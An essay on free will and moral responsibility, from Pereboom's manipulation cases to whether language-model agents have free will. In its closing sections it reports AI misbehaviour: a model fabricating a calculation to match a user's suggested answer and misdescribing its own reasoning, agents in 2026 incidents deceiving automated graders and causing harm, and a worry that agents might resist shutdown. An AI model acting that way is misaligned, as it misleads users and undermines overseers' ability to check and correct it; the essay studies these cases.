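### Steward on animals and agency

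In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that to act is to settle, at the time, what one's body will do. If the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled how a cat's legs would move, the cat would not be settling anything when it jumped off a wall. On her view, determinism would therefore rule out all agency, in cats and toddlers as well as in adults facing moral choices.

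Indeterminism matters far more for Steward than for Kane, who needs it only for occasional choices. Steward denies that what happens in an animal's parts always determines what the whole animal does. She therefore rejects mechanism, but she does not claim that animals have souls.

On Steward's view, if physicists established that the laws of nature were deterministic, it would follow that nobody had ever raised an arm or asked a question. Most people would probably conclude instead that acting does not require indeterminism. Steward can reply that we are more certain that animals act than that any theory of physics is complete. But that certainty supports indeterminism only for someone who already accepts her account of action. The hypothetical woman whose values determine which job she accepts seems to be acting, and a compatibilist can say that she settles the matter by deciding, even though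 earlier causes determined how she would decide.

### Mitchell's biological account

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell tries to give agents a causal role of their own without making it mysterious. According to a review in Mind Matters (2025), he accepts in *Free Agents* (2023) that randomness alone is not free will, but holds that quantum randomness leaves some "causal slack" in the brain. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) explain how an organism could use that slack.

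Potter and Mitchell begin with bacteria. A bacterium swims towards food when receptors on its surface start a chain of chemical reactions that controls its tail. The state of the cell's metabolism continually alters how this seemingly simple mechanism works. They conclude that the whole organism, rather than any single pathway, controls its swimming. They think brains are even more integrated, and that a "machine-like analysis" does not work for living things.

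Potter and Mitchell also argue that the details of neural activity often make no difference. A neuron may fire whenever it receives enough signals within a short period, whatever their exact timing. Neurons respond to patterns of signals, and evolution and learning have made them respond to patterns that carry useful information, such as whether food is present. List and Menzies made a similar argument about the woman who raises her arm to vote. Potter and Mitchell add that low-level physics does not determine what happens next, so these patterns, and what they mean to the organism, can influence the outcome. They consider this kind of agency necessary for free will but not sufficient, since free will also involves reasoning about one's own reasons.

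The biology is a good argument against explaining behaviour one part at a time, but a weaker argument for indeterminism. A deterministic chess computer can also ignore tiny differences in voltage and respond to the pattern that represents a position. *The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a reply to a later paper by Potter and Mitchell, objects that they have not shown that indeterminism makes anyone more responsible. On their own account, an organism gains control by constraining the randomness in its parts.

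Mitchell's position also depends on physics. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the universe is not deterministic and that philosophers should stop taking determinism as their starting point. But some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, are deterministic, and Balaguer argues that no evidence favours either the deterministic or the indeterministic ones. If a deterministic interpretation is correct, the causal slack does not exist. The bacterium would still swim towards food, and its metabolism would still affect how it swam, so most of Mitchell's explanation of organisms would still hold.

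## Pereboom's Professor Plum and agents made to decide as they do

Kane and Balaguer look for freedom in undetermined choices, while compatibilists think it matters more whether a choice comes from the person's own desires and reasoning. Derk Pereboom tested the compatibilist idea with a story about Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for his own gain. Plum thinks the murder over and wants to commit it, but a team of neuroscientists has made sure that he will decide to do it.

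### What compatibilists offer instead of an undetermined choice

Addicts are a problem for Huxley's view that people are free if they can do what they want, because an addict may take a drug he wants while wishing he did not want it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt responded by distinguishing desires to do things from desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving, to understand the patients, without wanting to give in to it. An unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to stay clean to determine what he does, so he acts against his will when he gives in to the craving.

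Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction. The craving would move him whatever he thought of it, so Frankfurt denied that his will is free. But Frankfurt held that the addict still takes the drug of his own free will, and can be responsible for taking it, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. In Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt's essay, the lecturer asks whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with one another, for example if the agreement resulted from an upbringing outside the person's control. Pereboom's story raises the same question.

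John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that people are responsible for actions that result from their own "reasons-responsive mechanism". By "mechanism" they meant the process that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, not the thesis that physical processes explain all behaviour. To test whether a process responds to reasons, we imagine the same process operating when the person has different reasons. Suppose a man takes a colleague's lunch from the office fridge. His deliberation responds to reasons if he would have left the lunch there after reading a note that she was diabetic and needed it. A compulsion that would have made him take it anyway does not respond to reasons.

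The process must also be the man's own. Fischer explains in *Review of Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life, by Derk Pereboom* that it becomes his own when the man sees that his choices have effects, accepts that others may fairly praise or resent him for those choices, and bases these beliefs on evidence. Fischer is willing to grant that determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, because he thinks responsibility does not require that ability.

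P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, started from the feelings people have about how others treat them. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. He noticed that people give up resentment on two sorts of grounds. They may learn that the person was pushed or did not know, and so showed no ill will. Or they may come to see the person as someone they can't have an ordinary relationship with, such as a small child or a man with severe delusions. In the second case, they take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or avoid the person.

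Strawson argued that determinism provides neither sort of ground. It does not imply that everyone who causes harm does so in ignorance, and it cannot imply that everyone is abnormal. He also thought that no theory could make people give up resentment, gratitude and adult love altogether. If they could choose to, he thought the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true.

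Strawson was right that victims feel resentment without first consulting physics. But he also wrote that people tend to take the objective attitude towards someone who was "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances". A sceptic can ask why a lack of control over one's formation should matter only when the result is unusual, since perhaps everyone lacks that control, even though not everyone can be abnormal.

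### Frankfurt's case against the need for alternatives

The consequence argument threatens responsibility only if responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) denied this requirement in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. In his example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will step in with a threat, hypnosis or direct interference in Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done anything else, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

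Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply, which holds that Jones had one small alternative because he could have shown the sign that would have made Black step in. But it is hard to see how the mere possibility of showing that sign could make Jones blameworthy.

Robert Kane and others raised a more serious objection. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, the story assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided differently after showing the sign.

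Pereboom designed another case to avoid this dilemma, as Caruso explains in *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction. He could refrain only if he first paid close attention to the moral reasons against it, and even then he might cheat. A hidden device would force him to cheat if he paid that much attention. He never does, and he cheats on his own, although nothing determined that he would. Joe had an alternative, since he could have paid more attention and set off the device, which would have freed him from blame. But he didn't know this, so Pereboom doubts that this alternative explains why he is to blame.

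Cases like Joe's are good evidence that responsibility does not depend on alternatives, but they support compatibilism less than they seem to. Black contributes nothing to what Jones does, but if determinism is true, the causes that leave a person no alternative also produce the action. Pereboom agrees with Frankfurt about alternatives but rejects compatibilism, because he thinks that to be responsible, people must be the source of their actions in a way that determinism rules out.

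Frankfurt anticipated this. He considered excusing anyone who acted *because* they could not have done otherwise, but noticed that this would leave the incompatibilist's argument largely intact. He preferred to excuse people only if they acted solely because they could not have done otherwise. Someone who also did what he really wanted to do could still be responsible.

### The four cases

Plum does what he really wants to do in each of Pereboom's four cases. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes.

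| Case | What makes Plum reason so selfishly | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts thinking, and a radio-like device makes him more selfish for the moment | |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | The interference is decades old |
| 3 | His community trained him to be selfish before he was able to resist | Training has replaced technology |
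| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world | Nobody arranged the result |

In every case these causes determine that he will decide to kill White, and he meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed:

- He acts in character, since he is often selfish, and the desire to kill is not irresistible.
- He wants to be moved by that desire, as Frankfurt's account requires.
- He would have decided against the murder if he had expected it to turn out worse for him, so his reasoning responds to reasons.
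- He can generally control his behaviour by moral reasons, and usually does when he has little to gain by ignoring them.

Malcolm's technician could make a boy run in any direction, wherever the ball went, but these neuroscientists get their way through Plum's own reasoning. Pereboom asks whether Plum deserves blame in what he calls the basic sense, which means deserving it simply because he knowingly did wrong, and not because blaming him would do some good. His argument runs as follows:

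1. Plum does not deserve blame in Case 1.
2. It cannot matter whether the scientists interfered a few seconds or forty years before the murder, so he does not deserve blame in Case 2.
3. No relevant difference separates this programming from training that he could not resist, so he does not deserve blame in Case 3.
4. It cannot matter whether other people brought about his selfishness, so he does not deserve blame in Case 4.
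5. Plum in Case 4 is like anyone else in a deterministic world, so if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame.

To support the fourth step, Pereboom replaces the scientists with a machine that formed by chance and has no designer. Plum seems no more to blame when this machine alters his brain than when the scientists do. Pereboom concludes that Plum is blameless in every case, and that the best explanation is that causes beyond his control determine his decision.

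Plum may seem blameless in Case 1 for a different reason, which is that he would not have killed White if nobody had pressed the button. People say "He wasn't himself" of someone who behaves badly under hypnosis or great strain, and Strawson observed that they resent such a person less. Pereboom makes this harder to say of Plum by specifying that he is sometimes this selfish anyway. But the button still overrides what Plum would otherwise have decided, whereas the programmers in Case 2 had no earlier Plum to override. So Case 1 gives little support to the claim that Plum is blameless in Case 2.

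### Mele's zygote

Alfred Mele's best-known example resembles Case 2 without the neuroscientists' programming. In a deterministic universe, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe to work out how to assemble the atoms of a zygote, a fertilised egg, so that the person who grows from it will bring the event about. She places it in a woman called Mary and never interferes again. The zygote becomes Ernie, a healthy, well-informed man who has excellent self-control and deliberates carefully. Thirty years later he judges it best to do what Diana planned, and does it.

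If Ernie did not act freely and does not differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic world, then they don't act freely either. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer tests the example by supposing that Ernie came from ordinary parents who had sex with equally specific intentions about what he would do at thirty. Their intentions don't seem to affect whether he is responsible as an adult. The comparison suggests that Diana makes Ernie look like a puppet without taking away anything that other people have. Someone who already doubts that other people are responsible can accept the comparison and conclude that Ernie isn't responsible in either case.

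Mickelson (2020) argues in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid* that Mele's premises show at most that nobody is free in a deterministic world, not that determinism is the reason. The reason might be that nobody creates themselves. In an earlier paper, she called this constitutive luck, or luck in the kind of person one is. Adding chance to Ernie's universe would not let him choose the zygote he grew from. If this luck is what rules out freedom, free will is impossible whether or not the world is deterministic, and the example does not help libertarians.

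### Finding something missing from the early cases

Some compatibilists take the "soft line", excusing Plum in some cases but not others. Fischer is inclined to excuse him only in Case 1, because the neuroscientists replaced Plum's deliberation with a process they secretly induced, and he never took responsibility for that process. In Case 2 they gave him only his starting dispositions, as genes and parents give everyone theirs, and Fischer thinks responsibility then depends on "how one plays the cards that are dealt one".

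Pereboom answers in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that brief outside influences on reasoning are common. A bad smell makes people judge others more harshly, and some people behave worse after hearing that their team has lost, but nobody concludes that their deliberation has stopped being their own. To show that Plum could have responded to other reasons, Pereboom supposes that the scientists induce 15 units of selfishness, the least that will produce the murder. If Plum had just heard about a large pay rise, the murder would have required 16 units, so he would have let White live.

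Eddy Nahmias suspected that people excuse Plum because they imagine the scientists turning up the dial whenever he seems to be weakening. So Pereboom specifies that their equipment cannot go above 15. He admits that some people may then feel less sure that Plum is blameless, but reminds them that the scientists had calculated that 15 would be enough.

In an earlier version of Case 1, the scientists controlled Plum from moment to moment. Pereboom introduced the button because several critics, including Demetriou in *The Soft-line Solution*, doubted that this Plum was acting at all. Buckareff similarly argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation changes the process leading to the murder so much that Plum no longer exercises intentional agency.

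The soft line has the advantage of agreeing with most people's reaction to Case 1. But its supporters have to identify something that the button takes away and a bad smell does not, and Pereboom can keep adjusting the story to put back whatever they say is missing. Fischer admits to important gaps in his account of what makes a process someone's own, but he thinks people are sometimes justified in keeping a distinction they cannot fully explain. That is reasonable in general, but less so here, because the two sides dispute whether the distinction exists. Fischer must also accept that a man whom scientists programmed from birth to commit a murder can deserve blame for it.

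### Holding Plum responsible throughout

Michael McKenna takes the hard line and accepts that the four cases do not differ in any way that matters. He recommends starting with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary man who thinks about his reasons and kills for money or advancement. It is at least not clear that Plum is blameless in that case. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it is not clear that he is blameless in Case 1 either, and Pereboom's argument needs that as its starting premise.

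Pereboom replies that someone who is unsure about Case 4 should be open to new considerations, and that Case 1 may be one. People rarely think about the distant causes of a murderer's decision, and the button makes those causes hard to ignore. McKenna can answer that the button also makes people likely to overlook Plum's reasoning. Neither philosopher has shown that Case 1 or Case 4 is the right place to start.

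McKenna's position implies that a man may deserve blame for a murder even when others altered his brain to make sure he committed it, which many people find hard to accept. The view is more plausible than it first appears, because blaming Plum does not excuse the neuroscientists, who may deserve more blame than he does. McKenna can also still excuse manipulated people who act on an irresistible urge or cannot understand moral reasons.

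Pereboom says that his argument is not "rationally coercive" and that a compatibilist who reacts differently to the cases is not irrational. But the argument does show that compatibilists have to explain why the abilities of a reasonable person are enough for desert, rather than just list those abilities and treat desert as obvious.

### Blame and punishment without desert

Pereboom's scepticism about free will does not depend on determinism being true, because he also rejects Balaguer's libertarianism and agent causation. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise in the basic sense.

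Pereboom would keep a forward-looking kind of blame. If a man has lied to a friend, she can ask why he did it and whether he thinks it was right, so that he recognises a habit of lying and tries to change it. The aims are to protect people, repair relationships and improve character. Pereboom thinks the friend would do better to express hurt and disappointment than resentment, which often provokes resistance. He allows fury when people must defend themselves, because fury, which bears and wolves also feel, involves no belief about desert. The man is a suitable target for forward-looking blame because he can respond to reasons. Pereboom therefore keeps the ability that Fischer and Ravizza emphasise, but not as a basis for desert. Fischer finds his own view and Pereboom's surprisingly close in practice.

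The law would have to change more than friendships would. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, courts consider consequences such as the prospects for rehabilitation, but the main justification for imprisonment is that offenders deserve it. Pereboom rejects that justification. He also has doubts about punishing people to deter others, since the same reasoning might justify framing an innocent person if the real criminal escaped. He compares dangerous criminals with carriers of a serious disease. Societies may quarantine carriers even if they are not to blame for being infected, but must not make their lives harder than safety requires, and should try to cure them. On this model, a state could detain a violent man while trying to rehabilitate him, but most ordinary prisons would be unacceptable. Some minor offenders would need only monitoring.

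The comparison with quarantine is a better argument against cruelty than against detaining the wrong people. A carrier can be quarantined before infecting anyone, so by the same reasoning a state might detain a dangerous person who has committed no crime. Those who believe in desert can simply object that the person has done nothing to deserve it. Pereboom would have to argue instead that detention does harm and that predictions of violence are unreliable.

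Pereboom also accepts that if determinism leaves nobody able to do otherwise, it would be unfair to tell an abusive husband that he ought not to have hit his wife, in the sense of "ought" that demands something of him at the time. One could still say that such abuse is bad and recommend that he stop, if he might become able to. Many people will think his wife is entitled to say more than that.

### What Sapolsky's case rests on

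Sapolsky also denies in *Determined* that anyone is morally responsible. According to Fischer's review, he wants people to give up the belief that they are active agents as well, which goes further than Pereboom. Alan Rome's review in The Freethinker quotes his view that behaviour results from "the determinism that came just before", which resulted from earlier determinism, and so on. Clark's sympathetic review, *What's Wrong With Determinism?*, also presents the book as an argument from causal determinism, and Clark thinks that accepting it could contribute to moral progress.

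Mechanism gives Sapolsky little support for denying agency. He describes in detail how brains produce behaviour, but, as with the man on Malcolm's ladder, this does not show that people's reasons have no effect. He does not rely on Libet-style experiments, which he concedes show only that brain activity predicts behaviour moderately well in artificial circumstances. Nor can he safely rely on determinism, since Mitchell draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same science.

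Sapolsky makes a better argument when he compares a Harvard graduate with the man who picks up the litter at the back of the graduation hall. Philosophy Now's *Determined by Robert Sapolsky* reports his conclusion that their lives differ only by chance. Neither chose their genes, their parents or the neighbourhood they grew up in. This would still be true if some events in their brains were undetermined, or even if they had immaterial souls, which they would not have chosen either. The argument therefore depends on people's lack of control over what formed them, and doesn't require determinism or mechanism.

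The graduate plausibly does not deserve an easier life than the man with the litter, but it is less clear that she would not deserve blame for cheating in her final examination. To conclude that she would not, Sapolsky needs the further claim that people deserve blame for an action only if they controlled what made them likely to do it. Fischer would say that she is responsible for how she played her cards. Philosophy Now's reviewer objects that this metaphor wrongly suggests that people choose how to play. Fischer can agree that her way of playing has causes she never controlled. He would add that she still weighed her own reasons in deciding to cheat, and would have been honest if those reasons had been different enough. Sapolsky can accept this description and still deny that it makes her deserve anything.

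## Whether language-model agents have free will

In Pereboom's story, neuroscientists arranged for Professor Plum to reason as he does. Engineers do something similar to every language model. They adjust billions of numbers until the program is good at continuing text, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of answer. To turn a language model into an agent, they add a memory, a way of making plans and tools such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. Such an agent clearly has a mechanistic explanation, since a computer calculates every step, but philosophers disagree about whether it could still have free will.

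### Three conditions and how to check them

List thinks a language-model agent could have free will. On his account, anything that meets three conditions has free will, whether it is a person, an ape or a computer program.

| Condition | What it requires | What to ask about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires | Do beliefs and goals explain its behaviour better than its algorithm does? |
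| Alternative possibilities | There are different courses of action it could take | Does the best explanation treat it as choosing between options? |
| Causal control | Its beliefs and goals are the difference-making causes of what it does | Does its behaviour change systematically when its beliefs or goals change? |

For each condition, List would ask what best explains the system's behaviour, the same test he used to deny that the chess program has free will. He treats a good explanation that attributes an ability to a system as evidence that the system has it.

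Suppose a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction. An engineer could print out every calculation the car made, but it would be more useful to learn that the car had classified the stop sign as an advertisement and would have stopped if it had classified the sign correctly. This explanation attributes to the car a goal and something like a mistaken belief, treats stopping as one of its options, and identifies what made the difference. List adds that people who want explainable AI systems have a reason to build ones that can be explained in this way.

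List's conditions for free will are not fully independent. He thinks that explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals already assumes that the agent has options, so on his view a system with intentional agency almost automatically has alternative possibilities. Someone who rejects these agent-level possibilities for people will reject them for software too. The remaining questions about AI systems are whether they have beliefs and goals, and whether these guide what they do.

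### A Minecraft agent and an imaginary drone

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025), a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued that some agents already meet all three conditions. One of his examples is Voyager, which researchers built in 2023 to play Minecraft, a video game in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and make tools. Voyager works in a loop:

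1. The language model GPT-4 receives a description of Voyager's surroundings and possessions and proposes a task, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It writes a short program to carry out the task.
3. Voyager runs the program in the game and reports the result to GPT-4, including any error messages.
4. If the task failed, GPT-4 rewrites the program and Voyager tries again.
5. If the task succeeded, Voyager saves the program for later use and GPT-4 proposes something new.

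Martela's other example, Spitenik, is a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He argues that the only workable way to explain either system is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this "functional free will" because it depends on whether observers need to assume free will to understand and predict the system. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he thinks both cases broadly apply to current agents built on language models.

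Voyager is much better evidence than Spitenik, whose behaviour is fictional. It also does well on causal control. GPT-4's proposed task becomes part of the instructions for the next step, so if someone replaced "make a stone pickaxe" with "catch a fish", Voyager would try to fish. However, a critic could explain some of its behaviour without goals. GPT-4 learned from a lot of writing about Minecraft, and it may propose a pickaxe because players usually make one at that point. This explains the choice of task better than it explains how Voyager recovers when an attempt fails because it has run out of sticks.

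List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he offers a method for deciding such cases and does not claim that current systems have free will. He also rejects Martela's distinction between functional and "physical" free will because it could make the functional kind sound inferior. He thinks there is only one kind, and that it belongs to agents rather than to the things they are made of. On his view, a phone would not acquire free will by running the right app, just as a person has free will but their brain does not.

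### Whether a language model believes anything

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by statistical patterns without reference to meaning. A model may also give two users opposite answers to the same question because they worded it differently. If it has no stable beliefs, it doesn't meet List's condition of intentional agency.

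The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that a system trained only to predict words might still develop beliefs, because beliefs would help it predict. For example, a program that has to continue a story about a journey from Prague to Toronto will do better if it has something like a map. They concluded that whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter", but their own tests showed how hard it is to find out. Programs that other researchers had designed to detect a model's beliefs failed after changes as simple as adding "not" to the sentences.

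There is better evidence that models represent facts about the world. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the locations of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Llama 2 models, even when they varied the prompts. But a model might contain this information without using it. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a small model used its representations. They had trained it only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and they could tell from its internal activity which squares each player held. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

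The internal board therefore made a difference to what the Othello model did, as List's account requires of a belief. This does not establish that a language model has opinions on subjects such as the minimum wage. If a model defends whichever opinion the user seems to hold, the most natural conclusion is that it has no settled belief on that subject, even if it reliably represents the geography of Canada.

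### What models report about their own reasoning

Asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor way to find out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified patterns of activity inside the model and traced how these influenced one another. Some patterns computed the approximate total, while others determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together these produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1.

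In another case, the researchers asked the model for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The tracing showed that the model had worked backwards from the researchers' answer to get 0.8. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, which gives 3.

These are single examples, and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later in 2025, Lindsey tested self-reports differently. He added the activity pattern for a particular concept to a running model, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, even with the most favourable settings.

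Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason for saying it.

These results make an agent's explanation after the event weak evidence of what guided its behaviour. A plan that an agent writes in advance and then uses, like Voyager's, is better evidence, because researchers can change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes. The results do not show that models lack something people have, since people made similar mistakes in the experiments with the *I Spy* board and the switched photographs. They also do not rule out that something like a reason guides a model's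 behaviour.

### Acting only when prompted

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people should regard machines such as self-driving cars as partners in "human–robot collaborations" rather than as acting on their own. In his account, people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. Many language models likewise produce nothing until someone types a request.

List answers that a system may have free will only while it is making choices, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant until it wakes. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long period and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. It would need an instruction to start, but could then take many initiatives of its own. A telephone helpline worker may do nothing until the phone rings, yet still choose what to say to the caller.

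Agents in use in 2026 fit only part of Nyholm's description. People still start them, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes people setting the end goal while the agent works out the means. But people do not always supervise those means. In *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, Verschure (2026) discusses incidents from mid-2026 in which agents caused harm through a live channel that their designers did not know was open. The agents' deception targeted the automated graders. Verschure blames the people who built and deployed the agents, and notes that the harmful tendency fell more than a hundredfold under the safeguards of ordinary use. Still, nobody had asked for the harmful behaviour, so the agents did more than carry out step-by-step instructions.

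*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs, across six models, in which agents had no assigned task. Some agents started projects, others investigated how their own thinking worked, and others wrote about their own nature. Several models did the same sort of thing in every run, probably because of their training. The agents also depended on a program that kept them running and fed their earlier output back to them.

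A more serious version of the objection concerns where an agent's goals come from. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". "Rigid" is too strong for Voyager, since nobody programmed it to seek a pickaxe at a particular moment, but its designers did instruct it to discover as many different things as possible. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a simulated town whose characters made plans from their own memories and motives. The paper finds a case for calling them genuine agents inside the simulation, though they sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they remembered.

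People did not choose their most basic goals either. If an outside origin rules out free will, the argument applies to Plum and perhaps to everyone, as Pereboom believes. A critic who wants to apply it only to machines would have to explain why goals from evolution and upbringing belong to a person but goals from training do not belong to a machine.

### A machine that believes it is free

In 2022, the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum defined free will as "the ability to violate physics" and concluded that a deterministic machine in a deterministic world cannot have it. They thought such a machine could still "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will. Their example was the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of a mind in which many processors compete for attention. They defined the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, which such a machine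 can do.

Under the Blums' first definition, people also lack free will unless their decisions break the laws of physics. List considers this requirement unrealistic, and judges and juries do not apply it. If the machine's belief is right, it must be about something the machine has, such as several options and a process that will select one of them. That is close to what List means by free will, so much of the disagreement is about what the term means.

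An incompatibilist can accept the Blums' conclusion without accepting their definition, on the grounds that a deterministic machine has only one possible future. Many language models select their words partly at random, so an agent can do different things in response to the same prompt. But this randomness gives the agent no more control over what it does, as with the chess program that uses a Geiger counter.

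### Consciousness and moral responsibility

List's conditions for free will do not include consciousness, which he defines as having a subjective point of view, so that there is something it is like to be the system. A being could in principle choose between options without feeling anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. Firms are a familiar example of agency without obvious feeling. Economists explain a company's decision to close a factory by its goals and options, and do not need to suppose that the company feels regret. List acknowledges that some philosophers think agency requires consciousness. If they are right, a system that feels nothing does not have free will, even if describing it as having goals predicts its behaviour well.

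List also separates free will from moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly have intentional agency, options and control, but people do not put them on trial, because apes largely cannot think in moral terms. An AI agent might have free will in List's sense and be no more blameworthy than a chimpanzee. Martela agrees that free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility, though he told Aalto University that it brings AI one step closer to it. He wants developers to give agents a "moral compass" from the start. That advice is sensible because a drone that chooses its own targets is dangerous whether or not it has free will.

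### Measuring six capacities

Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist who has worked on robots and brain models since the 1990s, thinks that people who credit AI with agency are mostly responding to its fluent language. In *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, Verschure (2026) proposes replacing the question of free will with six capacities that researchers could measure in animals, people and machines. He calls the combination Responsible Autonomy. The table gives his assessment of current AI.

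| Capacity | What it involves | Current AI, according to Verschure |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Simulating situations apart from what is happening now | Shallow, because training fixes the model's representations |
| Endogenous drive | Acting from needs of one's own | Absent, because people supply the goals |
| Leeway | Generating alternatives from one's own history | Absent, because variation is random and comes from human data |
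| Normative self-governance | Learning norms from dealings with others and being able to revise them | Absent, because models conform to norms that training imposes |
| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to commitments over time despite disruption | Approximated by a longer memory |
| Experiential ownership | Recognising actions as one's own by comparing intention with outcome | Absent |

He concludes that "no current AI system approaches Responsible Autonomy", a judgement he bases on how the systems work, not on a test. His proposed test, ESRA, starts by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. Researchers then interfere with each capacity and check whether a predicted change inside the system comes before the change in behaviour. For instance, removing the weight an agent gives to other people's interests should abolish its self-governance but leave its ownership of its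 actions intact. If the behaviour looks right but the internal change is missing, the system counts as a mimic. If a company does not let researchers look inside its system, the researchers may have to record a capacity as "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a failure.

Each capacity has its own measures. Diachronic integrity during one decision, for example, is

*T* = (*J* / *J*max) × ((*B*₀ − *B*ⱼ) / *B*₀) × *K*

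where *J* is how many steps the agent thinks ahead, *J*max is the most it could manage, *B*₀ and *B*ⱼ measure how evenly it is divided between competing plans at the start and end, and *K* is how coherent its thinking stays. Suppose an agent thinks 8 steps ahead out of a possible 10, narrows its spread from 0.9 to 0.3 and has a coherence of 0.75. Its score is 0.8 × 0.67 × 0.75, or about 0.4. The formula gives zero to an agent that had only one plan from the start. A person so honest that lying never crosses their mind might therefore score zero for integrity on that decision, which suggests that the formula measures deliberation better than commitment.

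ESRA improves on List's method in one respect, because interfering with a system can reveal causes that an outside observer would miss. But the conclusion that AI lacks drive depends heavily on how Verschure defines drive. He requires needs connected with the agent's own survival and social life, so an agent that pursues a goal people gave it doesn't qualify, however flexibly it behaves. He begins the second paper with Noor Inayat Khan, a wireless operator in occupied Paris who refused a chance to escape in 1943 and died as a result. Verschure can explain her choice by the weight she gave to other people. It is less clear why an agent that cared about other people but had no needs of its own could not choose freely.

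Verschure warns that an agent with needs of its own might resist being switched off, so he proposes a separate safety test of whether people can stop it. He also predicts that a system following norms supplied by its designers will do as well on simple tasks as one built to his specification, but will fail on drive, leeway and ownership. If it fails on none of the six capacities, or on all of them, he accepts that his theory is wrong.

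Nobody has yet built an agent to this specification or run any system through the full test. Verschure has made only a first application, to the incidents of 2026. He judged the agents deficient in drive, self-governance and ownership, and could not identify the rest. He says the theory gives no account of what anyone morally deserves. The test covers what an agent can do now, not how it came to be that way, so an agent that others had manipulated could pass. Professor Plum might pass, and Pereboom would still say he does not deserve blame.
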